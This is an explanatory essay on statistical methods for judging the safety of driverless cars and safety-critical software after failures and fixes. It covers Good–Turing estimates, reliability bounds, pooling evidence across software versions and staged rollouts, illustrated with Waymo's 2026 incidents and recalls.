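The unknown hazards are the difficult part. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that developers cannot anticipate every rare case, but ISO 21448 still requires them to determine how much such cases add to the remaining risk. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) lists the related statistical problem of working out how much of the operating domain the tested scenarios cover. Participants at an expert seminar found ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for machine learning, according to Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) in *Methods and Tools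 for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. It doesn't require a list of what the new kinds might be. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

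To see why it works, we can remove each of the *n* observations in turn and check whether its kind appears in the remaining data. The observation counts as new only if its kind occurred once, so *f*₁ of the *n* observations count as new.

Suppose a fleet has met 10,000 closed lanes and made 60 errors, which the engineers sort into 25 kinds. Twelve occurred only once. The chance that the next closed lane produces a new kind of error is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. If the maker fixed all 25 known kinds perfectly and broke nothing else, the error rate would fall from 0.6 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If it fixed only the kind behind a publicised incident, and that kind accounted for 5 of the 60 errors, the rate would fall only to 0.55 per cent.

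The estimate assumes that the observations are independent, which is false if three cars enter the same closure, and that future conditions will resemble past ones, which may be false in a new city. With only twelve single sightings, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by nearly a factor of two. The estimate also assumes that the system stays the same, so if the maker retrains it after the incident, the estimate applies only to the old version.

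The result also depends heavily on what counts as a kind of situation. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied this approach to wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. In one dataset, classifying situations by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the estimated share of poorly covered situations rose. With still finer distinctions, about 95 per cent of use fell into kinds that appeared fewer than five times in the data. That figure may reflect how finely they divided the situations as much as it reflects the risk, since a recogniser can work well at a tilt that is rare in the data.

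Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if none of the existing fixes would have prevented it. Under that rule, a maker cannot dismiss a repeat incident as a known problem if the maker's fix failed to prevent it.

They also deal with the problem that a developer that checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Their method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer looks. It is like tracking the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets in each session that no new kind of failure will appear. With one choice of stakes for testing a 10 per cent limit, each session without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05 and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. As long as the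 true chance of a new failure is 10 per cent or more, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So a developer that stops when the money reaches 20, which takes at least 62 consecutive clean sessions, will rarely stop too soon. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting points.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10 per cent. That may be good enough for a coding assistant whose work somebody reviews, but a self-driving car that made a new kind of mistake at one closed lane in ten would be useless. They acknowledge that the method also does not account for severity, so a very rare failure that kills someone counts the same as a trivial one.

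### What an incident does to the safety case

In a safety case, developers state coverage as specific claims that an assessor can dispute. In the York guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify that their tests cover every safety requirement, a sufficient range of conditions and combinations, the possible operating scenarios, and enough rare but dangerous events. They accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so they ask developers to leave as few unidentified as they can and to design the system to cope with those they missed.

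Their guidance covers only the period before deployment, but it has developers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a new hazard. Applying the same logic to an incident shows which claim failed.

| What the maker finds | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|
| Nobody had listed the situation | The list of operating scenarios is complete |
| It was on the list, but nobody thought it hazardous | The list of hazardous scenarios is complete |
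| It was a known hazard, but no test resembled it | The tests are sufficient |
| The system had passed a very similar test | The test platform represents the real system |

A successful replay adds one more test to the evidence that the system passes its tests, but it supports none of these claims. If the maker updates only the test results, the safety case gets longer and looks stronger, even though the incident has just shown that something else in it was wrong.

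After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber changed its software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Pedestrians do this every day, so the omission casts doubt on the list of scenarios and on the process that produced it. The fix added the missing scenario, but to justify claiming that the list was complete, Uber would also have had to look for other omissions, for instance by checking the list against recorded drives, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

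Fleets change too quickly for anyone to do this by hand after every release. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that safety cases for autonomous systems need continual updating as field data arrive, and that automated tools could help show what a change affects. One obstacle is that companies have no standard structure for their safety cases.

### Koopman's criticism of fly-fix-fly

Fly-fix-fly means operating a system, fixing each failure as it appears, and operating it again. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call it an anti-pattern, a common practice that looks sensible but does not work. They raise a similar objection, known as the pesticide paradox, to simulation. A system that developers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

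Koopman's main argument, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), is that the real world might contain so many kinds of surprise that fixing them one by one could never make a car safe enough. Each may be extremely unlikely, but together they can account for most of the danger.

Koopman (2018) compares two cases, one with 100 kinds of surprise and one with 100,000, each with 1 billion test miles. Suppose that in both cases all kinds are equally common and the cars meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, so testing produces about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, each turns up about ten times, and a maker that fixes them all leaves almost no dangerous surprises. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals about 1 per cent of them, and fixing all of those improves the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

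The maker can tell which case it faces by counting the kinds of surprise that have occurred exactly once. If there were 100 kinds, there would be almost none. If there were 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the Good–Turing estimate would give a 99 per cent chance that the next surprise is also of a new kind.

Phil and Junko apply the criticism to Waymo in *Quick Fixes Aren't Working for AVs*, a newsletter that Koopman co-writes. They count three quick fixes, for flooded roads, school buses and freeway roadworks, that were followed by further incidents and recalls. This record is troubling, but it is weak evidence for the argument about rare events. If rare events were the whole problem, each incident should look new, but Waymo's cars kept having trouble with school buses and roadworks, which are common. Repeated failures of the same sort suggest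 that the fixes did not remove the cause.

Koopman makes that second criticism too. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, and argues that retraining on it may not work. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that driving systems trained as a single network are especially hard to correct, but presents this as speculation.

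### The developers' best reply

Developers can answer that nobody needs to catch every rare case. Foretellix (2016), a company that sells testing tools for driverless cars, argued on its blog that some bugs would remain even in cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that waiting to remove them all would be immoral. Koopman agrees that developers don't need to catch everything. He asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and he thinks that for robotaxis it is not yet.

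A stronger reply is that one fix can address many kinds of unexpected events. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, proposed recreating such events in simulation and varying them to find the system's limits. He also recommended learning from near misses and combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on road tests.

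This could change Koopman's result considerably. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise come from 1,000 underlying weaknesses, each responsible for 100 of them. The same 1,000 surprises would reveal about 63 per cent of the weaknesses. If the maker fully repaired those, the rate would improve to one surprise per 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. So the disagreement depends largely on how far fixes generalise, and a maker can measure that by testing each fix on related cases that its engineers did not use to develop the fix.

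The other way to deal with many rare events is to use a safeguard that does not depend on recognising each one. When a car's confidence is low, it can slow down and ask a person for help. Koopman considers this the industry's real answer to edge cases, and thinks robotaxis could not currently operate without it outside very restricted conditions. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help and the remote assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and makes the right decision. If each of these four steps worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the safeguard would succeed in only about 81 per cent of cases.

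*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) uses the Austin school-bus incident of 12 January, in which the remote agent gave the wrong answer, to show how the last step can fail. The first step may be even harder, because learned components tend to be over-confident in situations that their training did not cover, so the car may not request help when it needs it.

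## How much earlier evidence survives a failure and a fix

Besides considering which situations the tests covered, a regulator has to decide after an incident how many of the maker's past successes still count. The old version may have passed thousands of tests before it failed, and the maker has since changed it. The failure casts doubt on whether the earlier tests were strong enough (sufficiency), and the change casts doubt on whether they still apply (carry-over). Statistics can't remove either doubt, but it can show how much new testing each one requires.

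### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of earlier demands. The probability that it handles *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with confidence 1 − *a* that a system's failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough demands without a failure to make (1 − *p*)^*n* at most *a*. A system whose failure probability is *p* or higher would then pass the test with probability at most *a*.

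For *p* = 0.001 and 99 per cent confidence, 0.999^*n* must be at most 0.01. That gives *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 demands without a failure. A target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had offered to show that the software could handle about 5,000 simulated demands, chosen to resemble real ones, without a failure. If the software failed, the regulator would insist on a fix before any new test, and nobody was sure how long the new test should be.

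At 99 per cent confidence, an inadequate system would rarely pass a single test, but it is more likely to pass eventually if the maker can keep retesting it. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 passes 1 per cent of the time, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts, even if nobody changes it.

The formula also assumes that failures don't cluster. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that includes the probability that one failure follows another. If that probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a system with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 63 per cent chance of handling 4,603 demands without failing, compared with 1 per cent if failures were independent. The three Waymo cars that entered the same closure in November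 2026 produced such a run. By the same logic, a fleet that passes one closure correctly 500 times in a night provides far less evidence than 500 independent tests would.

### Three ways to count after a fix

Suppose the reactor software fails on its 1,000th demand and the maker fixes the fault. The maker could count the 999 successes and discard the failure, arguing that its cause is gone. The regulator could require the new version's test record to start again from zero. Or they could count all 1,000 results and assume that the fix changed nothing.

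To compare these, Littlewood and Wright begin with a uniform prior on the failure probability, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *r* failures in *n* demands, the probability of each value *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *r*). With no failures, they need 4,602 demands to be 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 0.001, one fewer than in the calculation above. With one failure, they need 6,635 in total, regardless of when the failure occurred.

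The table shows how many further clean demands each method requires of the new version.

| First failure on demand | Forget the failure | Start again | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 3,603 | 4,602 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 2,570 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 1 | 4,602 | 2,033 |

Forgetting the failure gives an absurd result in the last row, where the software fails on the final demand and then needs only one more success. Starting again ignores the failure as well as the past successes. The regulator in the reactor case thought this was conservative because it gave no credit for the successes, but it is less strict than keeping everything when the failure comes early. Software that fails on its first demand is probably poor, and keeping everything makes it complete 2,032 more demands than starting again would. The two methods require the same number if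 the failure comes on demand 2,033, and starting again is stricter if it comes later.

The total rises to 8,402 demands with two failures and 10,041 with three. If the software fails on demand 1,200, it needs 5,435 more (the paper mistakenly gives 5,335). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it needs 4,702 more.

Littlewood and Wright argue for assuming that a fix achieved nothing, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one of them would barely help. The Good–Turing estimate also supports the assumption. If one kind of failure occurs once in 1,000 demands, the estimated chance that the next demand brings a new kind is about 1 in 1,000, which is no better than the old version's observed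 failure rate. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure.

A maker can fairly reply that a fault that appears early is likely to be common. It can support this by running the old version on recorded demands and counting how often the fault appears. If the fault is common, the assumption that the fix changed nothing is too pessimistic.

The assumption can also be too optimistic, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model omits this. In the last row of the table, a version whose fix introduced a fault with a failure probability of 0.001 would still pass the 2,033 new demands 13 per cent of the time. A simple precaution is to require the longer of two tests, the one for a fresh start or the one with all earlier evidence kept. The new version then always has to pass a full test, and a longer one if the old version failed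 early.

### How likely the system is to get through the next year

Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement on the probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. People who live near a reactor care whether the software will work every time someone needs it, and they can't learn that from a 99 per cent probability that *p* is below 0.001. With a uniform prior and *n* clean demands, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*). After 4,602 clean demands, that probability is 99 per cent for the next 46 demands but only 82 per cent for the next 1,000.

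If one of the *N* demands so far was a failure, the probability becomes *N*(*N* + 1)/((*N* + *m*)(*N* + *m* + 1)), which is roughly the earlier ratio squared. To keep the product at 99 per cent, each factor has to be about 99.5 per cent, so *N* has to double.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that *p* is below 0.001 | Total for 99% chance of 46 more successes | Total for 82% chance of 1,000 more successes |
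|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

Under this requirement, a failed test always leads to a longer one. Even if the old version fails on the 4,602nd demand, the new one has to complete 4,627 demands. The rule therefore guards against a bad fix at least as much as a fresh start does.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

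The uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to the software failing on more than half of its demands, and no one who believed that would connect it to a reactor. A more favourable prior would be more realistic, but when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which an assessor can rarely justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them could give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

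Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, from design reviews and simulation, that the failure probability is at most 0.00001, and will say nothing about the other 10 per cent. The least favourable place for that 10 per cent is just above the limit of 0.001, where an inadequate system is hardest to expose. After *n* clean demands, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

0.9 × 0.99999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.99999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*).

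This reaches 95 per cent confidence after 755 demands, while the standard formula for a failure-free run requires 2,995. If the assessor had been only 10 per cent sure at the start, it would take about 5,200. Good evidence from before the test can therefore save a lot of testing, but with weak evidence the worst case requires more testing than the standard formula.

A failure weakens the prior belief that a system is reliable, as well as its test record. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in a million demands and allow a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in a thousand. If the system first fails on demand 1,000, the probability of the lower failure rate drops to 2.4 per cent. Repairing the fault does not restore the belief, because the design reviews and simulations that supported it missed the fault. Sufficiency in numbers starts from this premise.

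*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single statement about a system's probability of failure, such as "90 per cent sure that it is at most 0.00001", becomes worthless after one failure. The worst prior that fits the statement puts 90 per cent on a perfect system, which the failure disproves, and the rest on a system that nearly always fails. Only the second possibility remains, however badly it fits the thousands of successes. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very good but not perfect, and has to divide the possible failure probabilities into at least three bands.

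Salako and Muhammad then repeat Littlewood and Wright's calculation with the failure probability divided into three bands, one below 1 in a million, one from there to 1 in 10,000, and one above that. Each band gets the same probability as under the uniform prior. The total number of demands needed for an 82 per cent chance of 1,000 more successes rises from 4,602 to 51,882 with no failures, and from 9,681 to 56,634 with one. The uniform prior spreads the top band's probability over values up to 1, and a short test rules out most of those values. The worst prior concentrates it where the failure probability is low enough to fit the test results but high enough to put the next 1,000 demands at risk. Much of the confidence in the original figures came from the smooth shape of the prior, for which nobody had offered any evidence.

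For some prior beliefs, no amount of testing is enough after a failure. If the middle band extends above about 1 in 5,000, the worst prior can put all of the band's probability at its upper edge, where a system has less than an 82 per cent chance of completing 1,000 demands. A regulator doesn't have to believe that prior, but the missing evidence is a reason to think that the system fails less than once in 5,000 demands, and more road testing won't supply it.

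### Giving credit for faults removed

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) took a more generous view of fixes in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the version of their theory for separate demands.

A fault that causes a failure with probability *λ* on each demand is still present after *T* demands only if it has not yet caused a failure, which has probability (1 − *λ*)^*T*. The chance that it causes a failure on the next demand is *λ*(1 − *λ*)^*T*. This is small when *λ* is large, because testing would have found the fault, and when *λ* is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is greatest at *λ* = 1/(*T* + 1), where it is less than 1/(*eT*), with *e* about 2.718. If the software began with *N* faults, the chance of a failure on the next demand is below *N*/(*eT*).

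With 10 faults and 4,603 demands, the limit is 0.0008, regardless of how many of the faults appeared during those demands. With 100 faults, it is 0.008. Unlike the 99 per cent figures above, this is a limit on the average chance of failure, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of *N*.

Bishop assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that the maker notices every failure and corrects its cause at once. These are reasonable approximations for a hand-written program with a careful maintainer. They fit a learned component poorly, because retraining rarely affects only one fault, and it is hard to say what *N* would count in a network whose errors don't come from separate mistakes in the code.

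Bishop says that faulty corrections and shifts in use make the failure rate rise and fall, but he expects the limit to hold over periods longer than those swings. A lasting change in use is more serious. In one of his examples, a branch of a program handles 1 per cent of the test cases but half of the real ones, which raises the limit 17-fold. A fleet that moves to freeways after driving mostly on city streets makes this kind of change.

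In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) uses the same idea to count failures over a fleet's whole life. If each failure leads to a successful fix with probability *f*, a fault causes 1/*f* failures on average before it is removed, so *N* faults cause at most *N*/*f*. For a hypothetical aircraft system with one dangerous fault and *f* = 0.1, the limit is ten failures. If one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.01, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each repair. If repairs take three months and the aircraft keep flying, the expected number is about 0.02.

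This is probably the best statistical case for operating a system and fixing it as failures appear. Bishop acknowledges that certifiers do not accept it and that the first users may bear more of the risk. The case also depends on having few dangerous faults and a good backup. With 200 faults, fixes that work half the time and one injury per 20 failures, the same formula allows 20 injuries.

### Failure rates too low to test

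Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is not enough to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

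Extrapolating from past fixes does not solve the problem with this calculation. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs found in six experimental programs. On that trend, one program would have reached the required failure rate only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

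Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for someone with no prior knowledge. A system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. An assessor who has tested a system for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have believed almost from the start that it would run that long. They recommend designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such a figure, and mention guidance for the British nuclear industry that allowed no claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

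Driverless cars have an easier target. Zhao and colleagues use a figure of about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States in 2013. At an average of 30 mph, that is roughly one per 3 million hours, about 3,000 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli allow for an aircraft system. By the formula for a failure-free run, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse than human drivers. A large fleet can drive that far, but usually not with one version of its software.

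### Pooling miles across software versions

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. If a company changed its software every month, each version would cover about 8.7 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the company could conclude only that the version's death rate was no more than about 32 times the human rate.

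More common events don't have this problem. A fleet that meets 10,000 closed lanes a month meets 4,603 in two weeks. With some allowance for clustering, that is enough to test on every new version whether the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, so the maker has little excuse for using old mileage to support that claim. Pooling mileage across versions is tempting only for deaths and serious injuries, because no single version can drive far enough to measure their rates.

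The case for pooling is that successive versions are usually much alike. They share sensors, brakes and most of their code, and developers intend each update to be an improvement. Zhao and colleagues add that the overall rate of serious failures may depend mainly on a simple safety system that stays the same while the learned parts change. In that case, a constant rate is a tolerable first approximation. Discarding data from 100 million miles of driving because of a one-line change would also be wasteful, and a company that lost its whole record with every update might put off updates that would save lives.

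However, a pooled average can hide a bad release. Suppose ten versions each drove 10 million miles with one crash per million, and the eleventh has five crashes in its first million. The pooled rate is 105 crashes in 101 million miles, or 1.04 per million, almost unchanged. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change and expansion of service can make past data less predictive. Waymo's August 2025 release made its earlier data less predictive of how its cars would behave around school buses.

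Pooling also makes it easy to leave out failures. A maker tends to change its software after an incident, so it can attribute each incident to a version that no longer exists while still counting that version's miles. This is the approach in the first column of the table for the reactor software. A total that includes a version's miles must also include its crashes.

A long record over many versions is better evidence about the company than about its newest release. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, it will succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 releases without a serious regression, the chance of one in the next release is still 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. If one of the 20 was bad, the chance is 9 per cent. This calculation does not use the number of miles driven with each release.

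An assessor can discount the old version's miles instead of counting all or none of them. Zhao and colleagues base the discount on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. They start from a 90 per cent belief that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers. With that belief, the old version needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. If the assessor were only 88 per cent confident, the share of Firefox changes that nobody traced to a new bug, their formula gives about 130 million.

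The new version needs 170 million miles, while the old one needed only 69 million, because the calculation for the old version used the 90 per cent belief about its design. The calculation for the new version uses only its resemblance to the old. An assessor with equally good direct evidence about the new version could use that evidence and ignore the old miles.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a small doubt about a new system can raise its expected failure probability. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the probability that the new system always fails, so the expected failure probability is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the old figure.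 A few tests without a failure would rule out a system that always fails, but not one that is slightly worse than the old one.

An assessor who is certain that the new version is better still cannot treat it as if it were the old one. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands, and the update reduces the second possibility to one failure in 1,000. The new version then completes 1,000 demands without failing. An assessor who kept the old odds would put its expected failure probability at about 1 in 2.3 million, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is about 1 in 3,700. The update made the system safer, but it also made any remaining fault harder to find, so a test without failures is weaker evidence that no fault remains.

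*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* criticises the usual choice between reusing all earlier evidence and reusing none. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse. A thousand clean winter scenarios are then worth about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the first thousand winter ones raise confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, but further winter driving adds little because it can't reduce the doubt about whether winter and summer are comparable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work in which earlier driving helps while there is still little data from after a change.

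How much the earlier miles count therefore depends on how confident the assessor can be that the change made nothing worse, which can't be worked out from those miles. That confidence can be close to 100 per cent if the maker only narrowed the operating domain. For a retrained network, the assessor has to compare both versions on the same large set of situations. A maker that wants credit for pooled miles should publish the miles and failures for each version separately, so that a regulator can apply its own discount.

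## Releasing the fix in stages and watching it

If mileage from before a change is weak evidence about the changed system, the new version needs its own record. Some of that record can come only from use on the road, because tests beforehand leave out situations nobody thought of. But the maker can choose how many people to expose while it collects the record, and how quickly to respond to problems.

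### What to settle before the release

A maker that starts watching a fix without a plan can explain away almost anything it sees. Before the release, it should write down what it will count, over how much driving, who will count it, and which result will stop the release.

A maker can keep its count of events low if it decides what qualifies as an event only after an incident has happened. For example, a Waymo car that tried to get around a traffic break in November 2026 drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and it is debatable whether that was another case of driving into a closed lane.

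As with Waymo's spring and autumn incursions, the count also needs a denominator, such as the number of closed lanes the cars met.

Waymo is well placed to count failures because it owns its cars and can search their recordings. It can still miss some, and if its monitoring catches only half of them, a period with no detected failures has to last twice as long to provide the same evidence. That is why the Austin school district's own count of illegally passed buses, which Waymo did not control, was so useful.

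Deciding how many incursions should stop the release involves a trade-off. Suppose an acceptable version would average one incursion during the trial and a bad version would average five. If the maker stops at the first incursion, it will halt 63 per cent of acceptable versions. If it stops at the third, it will halt only 8 per cent of acceptable versions and still halt 88 per cent of bad ones, but it must tolerate two incursions first.

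Waymo gave no such number in its June recall report to NHTSA. Koopman notes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company took no apparent action right after the first freeway incursion, on 11 April, and five more followed eight days later.

### From silent running to a small share of the fleet

The maker can first run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives the same live sensor data as the old version and works out what it would do, while the old version keeps driving. Nobody is exposed to the new version's mistakes. If a fleet meets 10,000 closed lanes a month and the two versions' decisions differ at 1 per cent of them, reviewers have 100 recordings to judge.

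Shadow mode has an advantage over replaying old incidents because nobody selected the situations. But as in log replay, only the new version's first decision gets a fair test. Comparing the two versions also misses any mistake they share. If neither recognises the cones, they agree, and no reviewer sees the recording. To find those cases, the maker needs a list of closures from another source, such as the road agency.

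Next, the maker can let the new version drive a small share of the cars. It should pick them at random within each city, so that cars running the old and new versions meet the same weather and roadworks. For example, if the fleet covers 2 million miles a week, 5 per cent of it covers 100,000. If the old version brakes hard once every 1,000 miles and the new one brakes as often, those cars should brake hard about 100 times in a week, give or take 10. A count of 150 in the first week would be a clear sign that the new version brakes too often.

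Collisions are too rare for that, so makers also watch for near misses. If cars stop just short of the cones 50 times for every time they drive through, makers can detect a change about 50 times sooner by counting near misses than by counting incursions, as long as the fix has not changed the ratio of near misses to incursions.

A company can install software gradually without testing it gradually. Waymo took 13 days to install its June remedy and kept its freeway restrictions for the first nine. Driverless service during the rollout could therefore have provided little evidence of how the new software handled a closed freeway lane.

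### How long silence has to last

Suppose the old version caused *r* incidents a week and the fix did nothing. If incidents occur independently and the amount of driving stays the same, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is *e*^(−*rt*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rt* is about 3, and to 1 per cent when it is about 4.6. So ruling out a useless fix with reasonable confidence takes a period without incidents about three times as long as the average gap between the old ones. That is ten or eleven days if the old version caused two incidents a week, and about three years if it caused one a year.

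Putting the new version in only 5 per cent of the cars means it takes 20 times longer to gather the same evidence, because the evidence depends on the total amount of driving. A small trial protects the public because any failures happen less often, but evidence that the fix works also builds up more slowly.

Ruling out a useless fix also doesn't show that the fix works well. A fix that only halved the failure rate would have a 22 per cent chance of producing the same period without failures. To show that the rate has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was, the maker needs a period ten times as long, or about 30 times the old average gap between failures.

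The failure rate measured just before a fix often overstates the usual rate, because makers act after a bad spell. Waymo's 13 listed freeway incursions all happened between 11 April and 18 May 2026, or 2.4 a week. But Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. Over the roughly 26 weeks from the middle of that month, the rate was 0.5 a week.

### Waymo's quiet summer

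Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. The incursions listed in the November recall documents start on 1 October, 14 weeks later. News accounts of that recall do not mention whether there were any in between, but suppose there were none. If the remedy had no effect and incursions continued at a rate of 0.5 a week, the chance of going 14 weeks without one would be about 1 in 1,100. Anyone who calculated this on 30 September would have been nearly certain that the remedy had worked.

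The calculation treats the 13 incursions as independent, but they happened on only three dates, with five on one and seven on another, so it is safer to count dates instead of incursions. Waymo's freeway service also came back gradually, so its cars may have encountered far fewer closures per week over the summer than before.

| How to count | Old rate per week | Chance of 14 quiet weeks if the remedy did nothing |
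|---|---|---|
| 13 incursions | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 3 dates | 0.12 | 20% |
| 3 dates, and half as much freeway driving over the summer | 0.06 | 45% |

The last row is hardly better than a coin toss. Half is a guess, since Waymo has not published its freeway mileage. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of reported incidents is overwhelming evidence or almost none.

Even the rate of 0.12 is uncertain, because it is based on only three dates. A different calculation doesn't need that rate. If the remedy did nothing and driving stayed constant, each date was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 40 weeks of freeway service, so the chance that all three fell in the first 26 weeks is (26/40)³, or 27 per cent.

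An incursion is much stronger evidence than a quiet period. Counting by dates, the quiet summer was about four times as likely if the remedy had cut the rate to a tenth as if it had done nothing. But an incursion on any given day is ten times as likely if the remedy did nothing, so a single one in October was enough to outweigh the 14 quiet weeks, and there had been eight by 6 November.

### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

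The maker can reduce the danger before it has any of this evidence by narrowing the operating domain on the day of the incident. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, after floodwater swept one of its empty cars into a creek, according to The Next Web. In recall report 26E026, filed with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that its restrictions covered all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

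The number of cars that drive into floods is the number of floods they meet multiplied by the chance that a car drives into one. A restriction reduces how many floods the cars meet, while a change to the driving software reduces the chance that they drive in. If a restriction keeps the cars away from 90 per cent of floods, the harm falls tenfold. The maker has to show that the cars obey the restriction and that it covers the hazard, which takes much less evidence than showing that the cars now judge water well.

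The restrictions did not keep an empty Waymo car off a flooded Atlanta road during storms on 20 May, and the company halted service in five cities, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the storm had flooded the city before any flash flood advisory. That suggests the restrictions depended at least partly on official warnings, so they could not protect a car when flooding came before the warning.

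Keeping cars off freeways, which NHTSA recorded as Waymo's interim measure in June, is easier to rely on because maps show which roads are freeways but can't show in advance where water will be. But the restriction moves some trips to city streets, which have more pedestrians.

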